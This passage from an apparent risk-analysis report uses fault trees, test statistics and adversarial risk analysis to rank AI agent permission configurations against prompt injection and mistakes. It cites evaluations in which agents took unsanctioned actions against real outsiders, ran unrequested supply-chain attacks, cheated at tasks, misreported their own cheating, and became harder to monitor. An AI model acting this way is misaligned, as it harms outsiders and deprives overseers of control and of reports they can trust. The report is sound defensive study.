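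Pan and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. On one, it reduced the average success rate across four models from 48.6 to 29.7 percent for indirect prompt injection, and from 76.9 to 45.2 percent for direct injection in the user's request. These reductions of 39 and 41 percent are smaller than the 70 and 48 percent stated in the paper's text. On another benchmark, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 6.8 to 1.4 percent, while the agent completed almost as many legitimate tasks as before.

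They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Replacing the focus on the worst outcomes with an ordinary average raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 from 48.4 to 77.8 percent, and removing the shared budget raised it to 81.3 percent. Both rates are higher than the 69.8 percent measured with no defence, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from each part.

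These tests count successful attacks but don't show whether the attacks that still succeed cause less damage. Pan and colleagues plotted the distribution of high-cost outcomes and found fewer of them with their method, but they calculated those costs with the same scorer that the method uses to block actions. The costs have no established relation to money or any other real loss, so a company that wanted to keep losses below $500,000 couldn't choose the corresponding budget.

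The method only determines whether an action may run, so it does not rank products or permission sets. In a fault tree it would be one more safeguard, and the operator would have to measure its miss rate.

### General frameworks for AI risk

Broader frameworks come closer to PRA because they estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. FAIR breaks risk down into how often a threat occurs, how likely it is to succeed and how much a success would cost. For attacks on A, the frequency is 0.001 per task, the probability of success is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and a leak costs $100,000, as in the earlier example, so the expected loss is $1 per task.

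Vulnerability scoring systems have a narrower purpose. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of individual software weaknesses, and the AI Vulnerabilities Scoring System (AIVSS) is an AI-specific counterpart. A severity score helps in deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't measure the risk of a configuration. For example, the language model in A and E could be equally vulnerable to prompt injection, but only A would let the document out. ATAG's database stores a severity for each attack, but the agent score measures impact by the number of interactions instead.

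Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted PRA to AI systems in general. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the framework, the assessor looks for hazards in four categories: a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, including its tools and access) and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor considers how each category could cause harm through both competence and incompetence. For example, a skilled agent with access to a shell could carry out an attacker's plan, while a clumsy one could delete the wrong folder. The assessor then traces paths from these sources to harm, and backwards from possible harms to what would enable them.

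This seems a good way to find scenarios that a fault tree might leave out. It is less suited to ranking similar configurations because its results are risk bands, and A and D could fall in the same band, as they do in a risk matrix.

Murray and colleagues (2025) propose a six-step method for estimating risk numerically. The analyst selects representative scenarios and breaks each one into the frequency of attempts, the chance of completing every step and the resulting damage. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then estimate how much an AI system would change each number, guided by its benchmark results. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a plausible value for every uncertain number and recalculates the risk. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

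The method has so far focused on people using AI to attack others. Barrett and colleagues applied it to cybercrime, treating AI as something that can increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage it does. An operator could adapt the method to permissions by asking experts how much shell access, rather than a more capable model, would change each of these numbers.

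The simulation can understate the uncertainty if it draws each value independently. Suppose the three rates behind A's risk from mail attacks could each be up to three times too high or too low. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the corresponding range is 0.15 to 6.7 leaks in 100,000 tasks. If all three rates are wrong in the same direction, the range is 0.04 to 27. The errors might well share a direction, because more skilled attackers could send more instructions, write more persuasive ones and evade the monitor more often.

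Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say "is rarely justified". They explain that modellers keep making the assumption because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly. A model with five uncertain numbers has ten pairs, and one with ten has 45. The office assistant's seven rates already make 21 pairs, and nobody is likely to have data on all of them. Jackson and colleagues advise keeping models small. For the office assistant, it probably makes sense to model only the dependence between the monitor and the approver, and to treat most other pairs as independent until there is evidence otherwise.

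A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram of events in which each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The approver's table would have one miss rate for emails that the monitor flagged and another for those it missed. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of an event's table, so an event with ten such causes needs 1,024 entries. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so an agent that rewrites a blocked email and tries again causes the same difficulty as in a fault tree.

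Most of these models are also static. They describe one attack path against one set of defences, although attackers and defenders change their methods during an attack and from month to month. Jackson and colleagues consider adding time and responses to the models, but this would require many more numbers. The alternative is to update simple models often, but participants in the workshop behind the paper doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. Updating is easier for an operator with one agent and a few configurations, who could repeat the calculation whenever the agent's underlying model or tools change.

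Wisakanto and Murray co-wrote the paper, so its summary of their frameworks isn't an independent review. The paper does acknowledge that these AI models are hard to validate, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and there is little documentation of near misses. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with flood records. The paper suggests checking whether a model's results change greatly when its inputs change slightly, and whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong. For example, the office assistant's fault tree would give equally stable results if the analyst had forgotten a route by which documents could leave.

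Operators of ordinary agents could check a ranking more easily, because leaked documents are much more common than catastrophes. At the illustrative rates, a million tasks would produce an average of 12 leaks under A and 3.6 under B. That difference would usually be large enough to show whether the ranking was right, if the company detected the leaks.

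## Unknown failure rates: what tests, incidents and experts can supply

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system many times and count its failures. This works for the office assistant's mail monitor, which misses one harmful email in five. If the company sent the monitor 400 harmful emails and it missed 80, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 16 to 24 percent. Counting is much less useful for the mistaken email, which happens once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tries the assistant on 300 tasks will almost certainly see no mistaken emails, whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000.

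### What clean tests can establish

A series of tests without a failure does at least give an upper limit. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of $n$ clean tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. To lower it to 0.00001, the example's rate for mistaken mail, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 470,000 if one failed. Few test programmes are that large. OpenAI's report on the safety testing of its new flagship model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even with no failures, a simulation of that size would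 leave the limit at about 0.000055, more than five times the example's rate.

The 95 percent describes the procedure. It means that a rate above the limit would produce a clean series less than one time in 20, which isn't the same as a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the limit. For a statement of that kind the analyst needs a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed before testing. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta($r$, $s$), which has a mean of $r/(r+s)$. After $k$ failures in $n$ tests, it becomes Beta($r+k$, $s+n-k$), so the new mean is

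$$\frac{r+k}{r+s+n}$$

This mean is the probability that the next task fails, so it is the number to put in the fault tree. If the analyst starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, 300 tests without a failure give a mean of 0.33 percent. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which puts more weight on very low and very high rates, gives 0.17 percent. Both priors are reasonable, and the test results can't show which is better.

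Both calculations assume that the tests resemble the agent's real work and are independent of each other. If a company runs the same ten tasks 30 times each, it learns a good deal about those tasks and much less about the other things its staff will ask for. OpenAI similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Rates too low to test

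Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of software such as flight controls. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of US aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 aircraft years. By the formula above, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Testing many copies in parallel would shorten the time, but not nearly enough to make the test practical.

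Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy doesn't avoid the problem, because testing can't establish that programs fail independently at such low failure rates. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Testing each program separately is easy, but the calculation depends on independence, and the joint failures that would disprove it are as rare as the system failures that engineers couldn't observe.

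Testing is more practical for agent permissions. At 50 cents a task, 300,000 simulated tasks would cost $150,000, which a large company could afford, although it would have to start counting again whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the tools. The argument about redundancy is also less of a problem, because today's safeguards fail often enough that a company can test them together. If the monitor misses 20 percent of harmful emails and the approver misses 30 percent of those, 500 harmful emails should produce about 30 joint misses. The company can count these directly instead of assuming that the two safeguards fail independently.

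For rates that remain out of reach, later researchers have tried to get more out of a limited number of tests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't have to supply a whole prior, only one belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most $y$". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the worst result. After $n$ clean tests, that is the prior which puts the remaining doubt, $d$, on a single higher rate $z$:

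$$\max_{z > y}\ \frac{(1-d)\,y\,(1-y)^n + d\,z\,(1-z)^n}{(1-d)(1-y)^n + d\,(1-z)^n}$$

A very high $z$ would add little to the estimate, because an agent that failed so often would be unlikely to pass the tests. The worst $z$ is low enough to have gone unnoticed. Suppose the company is 90 percent confident that the assistant mails documents outside by mistake in at most 0.0001 of tasks. Before any tests, the worst case is that the assistant always fails if this belief is wrong, so the probability of a mistake in the next task is about 10 percent. After 300 clean tasks, the worst-case probability is 0.00023, or about 0.001 if the company started with only 50 percent confidence. The tests rule out very high failure rates, but the result still depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from other evidence, such as a record with similar assistants.

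In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small set of queries to forecast the worst cases in sets up to a thousand times larger. A language model's answers are partly random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can estimate that probability even when it is far too small for the harmful answer to appear in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They fitted this pattern on the small set and extrapolated it to the larger ones.

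This could let a company learn something about 300,000 tasks from a few hundred, but only if the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. That is a fair assumption for honest mistakes but not for attackers, who choose unusual inputs on purpose. The method is also harder to apply to an agent that makes a harmful call after 30 steps than to a chatbot that gives a single answer. Both methods add an assumption to the test results that the company has to decide whether to accept, so neither really refutes Butler and Finelli.

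### Published rates and the conditions behind them

Incidents can also supply failure rates, but the number of tasks the agents attempted is usually unknown, as it is for the PocketOS deletion. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is more informative because AISI reviewed every run. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of these runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The resulting rate is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent.

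The average combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts, a rate of 21 percent (interval 10 to 36). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, in 35 attempts. The other five models had no such runs in 44 attempts, so the zero-failure formula puts their average rate below about 7 percent. This does not prove that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

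Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the upper end of the overall interval would exceed 20 percent. The conditions were also unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block such behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

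AISI then built a test for the most serious behaviour, a supply-chain attack, in which someone tries to slip malicious code into software that other people use. The test, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each run five times, again with the classifiers off. Although nobody asked the models to attack anything outside the challenge, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to the more exact figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

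The gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be chance. The margin of error on Astra's rate would be about 4 percentage points if all 500 runs were independent, and about 9 points if the five runs of each challenge always ended the same way. Sol's rate is far below Astra's even with the wider margin. An operator who measured the rate on Sol and kept using it after upgrading to Astra would underestimate the new rate by a factor of almost five.

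A model update or one added sentence in the task can change the failure rate even more. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the test on eight models, Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60 percent of samples and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, although the newer model may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised a test. Souly and colleagues took ten challenges that had led Astra to attack especially often and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A rate measured without that sentence would be about six times too high for an operator who includes it, even though the sentence isn't itself a permission.

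When the conditions stay the same, the rates do seem to repeat. In the later test, Astra's rate was 32 percent and Sol's was 7 percent, close to the earlier results. The difficulty is that the conditions almost never stay the same between a published test and a company's own configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much they matter, because several organisations have published rates for roughly similar misbehaviour:

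| Event | Where it was measured | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action against real outsiders | AISI's July runs, live internet | 3% (1 of 35) |
| Out-of-scope supply-chain attack | AISI's simulation | 6.3% |
| Attempted cheating | AISI's cyber evaluations | 12.6% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI's own test | 48% |

The cheating rate comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which gives 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on the same measure. Cheating here means taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. The last figure comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which quotes OpenAI's announcement. In OpenAI's test, Astra went beyond its target 0 percent of the time, so OpenAI and AISI rank the two models in opposite orders. Both results could be correct,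 because the tests put the models in different situations. An operator choosing between the models would have to judge which test is more like its own work, and an office assistant's work may well resemble neither.

A rate of zero needs the same care. GPT-5.5 never attempted the attack in AISI's later test, but when it stopped short, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the attack being harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such models could misbehave more often where the obstacles are smaller. A shell with more rights would reduce those obstacles, so a low rate measured under tight permissions may not hold under loose ones.

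Asking a model what it would do can't replace testing it, although it would take much less effort. In a simulated replay of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 increasing evidence that its target was a real person. As the evidence grew, the model more often agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone, but it attacked just as often. Models also don't reliably report what they have already done, as AISI found when it asked them about cheating.

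For the office assistant, the most relevant published rate is how often an agent follows instructions hidden in what it reads. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent per query with Astra, which means the failure rate fell from 3.8 to 0.2 percent. The example's 0.05 looks pessimistic by comparison. But OpenAI had used the same kind of automated attacker to train the model, and the products that Zhou and colleagues tested behaved unsafely in 75.8 percent of comparable runs, about 360 times OpenAI's rate. Configuration A would have 0.24 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks at OpenAI's rate and about 15 at Zhou and colleagues' rate.

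Even which of two models is more vulnerable can depend on where the attacker's instruction is placed. Pan and colleagues found that, without any defence, attacks in the user's own request succeeded 94.5 percent of the time against Qwen2-72B and 87.8 percent against Llama3-70B. When the instructions were hidden in outside material, the rates were 23.8 percent for Qwen2-72B and 45.5 percent for Llama3-70B. Both models are old, but a test should still place instructions where the attacker can. The office assistant's attacker writes from outside, so only the second pair of figures would be useful.

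Published miss rates for monitors are fewer and cover a narrower range of cases. Anthropic's classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands (95 percent interval about 9 to 13 percent), and Yang's judges missed 10.5 percent of harmful actions (about 8 to 13 percent). The agreement offers limited reassurance, because all of Yang's safeguards missed most of the risky scripts in another test set. The intervals cover only sampling error within one set of test cases, not the much larger uncertainty about whether a company's own cases resemble that set. A miss rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero.

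Multiplying Astra's 29.2 percent by a classifier's 11 percent would give about 3 percent, a figure that describes no real product, because the two rates come from different kinds of test. Anthropic measured its classifier on inserted coding commands, whereas the actions in AISI's test were often deceptive. Upgrading the agent can also change the monitor's miss rate. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Suppose an upgrade made the office assistant 18 times less likely to follow a malicious instruction, in line with OpenAI's figures, but doubled the monitor's miss rate to 0.4. A's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5, but leaks from honest mistakes would become more common and make up four fifths of the new total.

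### Asking experts

When no test or incident fits, the analyst can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people who know the subject. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the question and privately gives an estimate. The group then sees the estimates and discusses why they differ, and each expert privately revises their own. Finally, the analyst combines the results. Experts estimate in private so that they don't simply follow the most senior or most confident person.

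Experts in this method give a most likely value and a range, for example "probably one mistaken email in 100,000 tasks, and almost certainly between one in a million and one in a thousand". The ranges are useful only if the experts are well calibrated, meaning that their 90 percent ranges contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates as an obstacle to modelling AI risk. Hardly anyone has had the chance to check a forecast about agent permissions, whereas weather forecasters get feedback every day.

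The method of combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the rate of mistaken mail at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The ordinary average is 0.00034, almost entirely because of the third expert. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.00002. In 100,000 tasks, A would leak about 6.7 documents by mistake using the ordinary average and 0.4 using the geometric mean. The ordinary average makes sense if each expert might be the one who is right, because a one-third chance of a high rate is dangerous. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making noisy guesses at the same quantity. An analyst should at least report both.

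Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, because few people know both AI and the field in question. They do so only after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. Model estimates are easy to repeat whenever a tool or model changes. However, research on correlated errors suggests that language models often make the same mistakes, so ten models may provide less independent evidence than ten experts. It is also awkward to rely on a model to estimate how often similar models fail.

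### Carrying the uncertainty through the tree

The experts' ranges can then go into a Monte Carlo simulation of the tree. To compare two configurations, the analyst should use the same random draws for both and count how often each is safer. Looking at each configuration's range of results separately can be misleading. If the mail monitor's miss rate is between 0.05 and 0.3, A has between 0.3 and 1.8 expected leaks per 100,000 tasks, and B has between 0.09 and 0.54. These ranges overlap, but B is safer in every draw because the unknown miss rate is the same in both configurations.

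The simulation requires a distribution for each rate. When the analyst has no good reason to prefer one shape over another, they can use probability bounds instead, giving only a lowest and a highest value for each rate. In a tree made of AND and OR gates, raising a rate never lowers the risk, so the lowest values together give the lower bound on risk and the highest values give the upper bound. If the analyst knows a little more about a rate, such as its mean, they can draw two curves, called a probability box, that enclose every distribution consistent with that information.

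Bounds can also deal with unknown dependence. If two events have probabilities $p$ and $q$, then whatever the relation between them,

$$\max(0,\ p + q - 1) \ \le\ P(\text{both}) \ \le\ \min(p,\ q)$$

Suppose the company knows that the monitor misses 20 percent of all harmful emails and the approver misses 30 percent, but doesn't know whether they miss the same ones. The share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, so B's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks lie between 0 and 1.2. The upper bound equals A's risk, as the earlier proof requires. Bounds like these avoid unsupported assumptions but are often too wide to be of much help. They are most useful for finding comparisons that the missing information can't affect.

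### One uncertain rate used twice

A common mistake is to treat one uncertain rate as two independent ones. Suppose the company adds a second copy of the mail monitor to A. It has hardly tested the monitor, and it describes its belief about the miss rate $q$ by Beta(0.5, 2), which has mean 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that, whatever $q$ is, the two copies miss emails independently, perhaps because each one's verdict is partly random. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 to conclude that both copies miss 0.04 of harmful emails would be this mistake.

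This is wrong, because the two copies have the same miss rate. If the monitor is worse than the company thinks, both copies are worse. The right quantity is the average of $q^2$, which is larger than the square of the average by exactly the variance of $q$:

$$E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q) = \frac{0.5 \times 1.5}{2.5 \times 3.5} \approx 0.086$$

The probability that both monitors miss is more than twice the simple product. A simulation gives the right answer if the analyst draws $q$ once and uses it for both monitors, rather than drawing it separately for each.

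The error is large enough to change a ranking. With two independent monitors, A has 0.24 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks, compared with 0.36 for B. With a joint miss rate of 0.086, A has 0.51 and falls behind B. Unlike in common-cause failure, the shared factor here is the company's uncertainty about the miss rate, which testing can reduce. If the monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful emails in a test, the distribution becomes Beta(20.5, 82). Its mean is still 0.2, but the average of $q^2$ falls to 0.042, so A with two monitors has 0.25 expected leaks and is ahead of B again.

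The same reasoning applies wherever a rate appears more than once, such as when an attacker makes repeated attempts against one monitor, or when an approver of unmeasured skill handles both mail and shell commands.

### Choosing the next test

Comparing the cut sets shows which configuration is safer in every pair of the original five except A and D. Further tests can therefore change the ranking only if they bear on that pair or show that an assumption behind the other comparisons is false. A is slightly safer at the illustrative rates. The table shows how far each rate would have to move, with the others fixed, before D became safer. The last column gives the approximate number of trials needed for a 95 percent interval around the example's value to exclude that point.

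| Rate | Value in the example | D is safer if it is | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver misses an email that passed the monitor | 0.3 | below 0.17 | 45 |
| Monitor misses a harmful shell command | 0.5 | below 0.42 | 150 |
| Monitor misses a harmful email | 0.2 | above 0.24 | 420 |
| Agent follows an instruction by mail | 0.05 | above 0.061 | 1,400 |
| Agent follows an instruction by shell | 0.02 | below 0.017 | 7,400 |
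| A malicious instruction arrives | 0.001 | below 0.00047 | 13,000 |
| Agent mails a document outside by mistake | 0.00001 | above 0.000021 | 290,000 |

The company can therefore most easily do without a measurement of the rate that is hardest to measure. Measuring it would take 300,000 test tasks, which would cost far more than testing with a few hundred harmful emails and commands and would be no more likely to determine the ranking.

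Of the two cheapest tests, it makes sense to run the approver test first, because its result determines whether the shell monitor's miss rate matters. The shell monitor test looks more likely to produce a surprise, since published miss rates fall on both sides of the break-even point of 0.42. Anthropic's classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands, which would make D much safer than A, while Yang's safeguards missed most of the risky scripts, which would leave A safer. But the break-even point assumes that the approver misses only 30 percent of the emails that reach them. If the approver in D missed 86 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the shell monitor would have to miss less than about 8 percent of harmful commands for D to be safer, and both published results are worse than that.

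To find 45 harmful emails that get past the monitor, the company would have to send it about 225, which would also give a rough estimate of the monitor's miss rate. It would then have to mix the 45 into a normal day's mail, since an approver who knows about the test will read more carefully than usual. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. If the company only needed a ranking, it could often stop sooner. If the approver let through 95 percent of the emails, A would be safer with any shell monitor that missed more than 3 percent of harmful commands, and the company could skip the second test.

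## Attackers who respond to the chosen permissions

Attackers choose their route, and they may do so after finding out which safeguards a company has. The company therefore can't measure which route they will use next year the way it can measure how often its monitor misses the harmful emails in a test set. The usual formula for risk is probability times loss. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that if an intelligent adversary watches the defender's decisions and reacts to them, the defender has to condition the probability on those decisions. For example, an attacker whose emails never get through may well try the shell, whereas a reactor's pumps don't fail more often because an engineer has reinforced a valve.

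The example uses fixed rates, so it doesn't account for attackers who respond to the chosen permissions. In both C and D, the agent follows 5% of malicious instructions by mail and 2% by shell, even though only D has an approval step for mail.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had the same argument about terrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might release, such as anthrax. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes the model as an event tree with 17 stages, which DHS based on earlier reactor studies. Twelve stages were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to attack. The other five were opportunities to intercept or detect the attack. The model treated every stage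 as a random event, with probabilities from experts, and ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths.

In its full review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the model. The committee found mathematical mistakes and also objected to how the model represented terrorists. It argued that the analysis should produce the probability of an attacker's choice rather than take it as an input. The analyst should describe what attackers want, what they can do and what they can see of the defences, and then work out which attack they would prefer. The committee objected to relying exclusively on experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions, and recommended using models of intelligent adversaries alongside event trees.

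In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of PRA for terrorism, arguing that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural or engineered hazards in this respect. They estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. This is a reasonable way to describe uncertainty, since an analyst can be unsure whether an attacker will attack just as they can be unsure whether a pump will fail. But it is harder to use the estimate to choose a defence, because the choice may change the probabilities in the estimate.

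Brown and Cox (2011) responded with a series of small counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and chooses the third, so the attacker's use of the ranking makes it wrong. In another, the attacker doesn't know what will work and tries whatever the defender ranks first, so even a randomly generated ranking would prove correct.

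Few attackers will ever see a company's fault tree, so these two examples may not matter much for agents. In a third example, the attacker doesn't need to see the defender's analysis. An attack has a 60 percent chance of success at one port and a 30 percent chance at another, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each. If the attacker knows only what the defender knows, they will attack the easier port, and the defender should concentrate on protecting it. This saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 from splitting the defences.

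But suppose the attacker can first find out whether the attack on the easier port would work. In the 40 percent of cases where it wouldn't, they attack the other port instead. Protecting only the easier port still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defences now saves 576,000. The best defence has changed even though the defender's information about the ports is the same. Attackers could research an AI agent this way quite cheaply if they can buy the same product and test instructions on their own copy.

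Researching a target can also discourage attackers. If they could check both ports, they would find in 28 percent of cases that neither attack would work. This is less likely to protect an office assistant, because attackers can send it another email with almost no effort.

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample doesn't provide a better method. They also cited research that found expert predictions of political actors' behaviour slightly less useful than random guesses. This counts against eliciting attack probabilities,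 but it should also make analysts cautious about eliciting attackers' goals, which many of the alternatives require.

The critics weren't independent of each other either. Brown, Cox and David Banks all contributed to the Council's 2008 report, according to the reference list of *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, a case study of Somali piracy that uses a method Banks helped develop.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

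Game theory is one way to calculate the attacker's choice instead of taking it as an input. It usually assumes that both sides know each other's goals and chances of success. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) criticises this assumption as unrealistic. A game can also have several equilibria, which leaves the defender unsure what to expect.

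Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) proposed adversarial risk analysis as a middle way. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that it takes the point of view of only one side and doesn't assume common knowledge. The defender describes what they believe about the attacker's goals, abilities and information, including how uncertain they are. They then solve the attacker's decision problem for each possibility, which, as Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, explain, produces a probability distribution. If $d$ is the configuration, $a$ is an attack and $U(a,d)$ is the attacker's expected payoff, the probability of each attack is

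$$P(a \mid d) = P\big(U(a,d) \geq U(a',d)\ \text{for every other attack } a'\big)$$

$U$ is random because the defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants or believes. If $L(a,d)$ is the probability of a loss when the attacker chooses $a$, the risk of the configuration is

$$P_d = \sum_a P(a \mid d)\,L(a,d)$$

The company can keep using PRA because the fault tree still supplies $L$. It only has to replace the fixed split between mail and shell with one that depends on the configuration. Analysts have applied adversarial risk analysis to piracy and counterterrorism, and *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) extended it to computer security. The method's main weakness is that its results are only as accurate as the defender's beliefs about the attacker.

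### What approval is worth when attackers choose the route

Consider an attacker who wants a confidential document and knows the configuration. In C, a harmful email gets past the monitor 20 percent of the time, and a harmful shell command 50 percent of the time. In D, the approval step reduces the figure for email to 6 percent but doesn't affect the shell. The shell is the better route in both. If attackers can steer every instruction that the agent follows (0.07 in all) to the shell, the risks per task are

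$$P_C = 0.001 \times 0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.00001 \times 0.2 = 0.000037$$

$$P_D = 0.001 \times 0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.00001 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.0000356$$

Approval now reduces the risk by 4 percent, compared with 38 percent in the fixed-rate model. All of that reduction comes from catching honest mistakes. A has no shell, and if its rates stay the same, D is about three times as risky as A, rather than 13 percent riskier. The order of the five configurations doesn't change. For D to be safer than A, the shell monitor would have to miss less than about 16 percent of harmful commands, instead of 42 percent.

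Most companies won't know how well informed their attackers are. If half of the attackers steer the agent to the shell and the other half behave as in the fixed-rate model, C has 2.95 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks and D has 2.46, a reduction of 17 percent. This is a very simple form of adversarial risk analysis, with one uncertainty about the attacker.

Approval becomes much more valuable if the company also improves the shell monitor. The table assumes that attackers can direct all 0.07 to whichever route is more likely to succeed.

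| Monitor misses a harmful shell command | Expected leaks in C | Expected leaks in D | Reduction from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.56 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.46 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.76 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 70% |

Once the monitor misses fewer than 20 percent of shell commands, improving it further doesn't help C, because attackers switch to mail. Further improvement still helps D until the miss rate reaches 6 percent. The two safeguards therefore work best together, but an analyst who calculated the importance of each one at fixed rates would not see this. Attackers this good at steering might also do better against A than the example assumes. If the agent in A followed 7 percent of malicious instructions by mail, A would have 1.6 expected leaks instead of 1.2.

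### When a safeguard can make things worse

In this calculation, the attackers cancel nearly all of approval's benefit, but they can't make D riskier than C. Let $L_X(a)$ be the probability of a leak per task in configuration $X$ when attackers use strategy $a$. Approval can stop some leaks and doesn't cause any, so $L_D(a) \leq L_C(a)$ for every strategy. If $a^*$ is the best strategy against D, then

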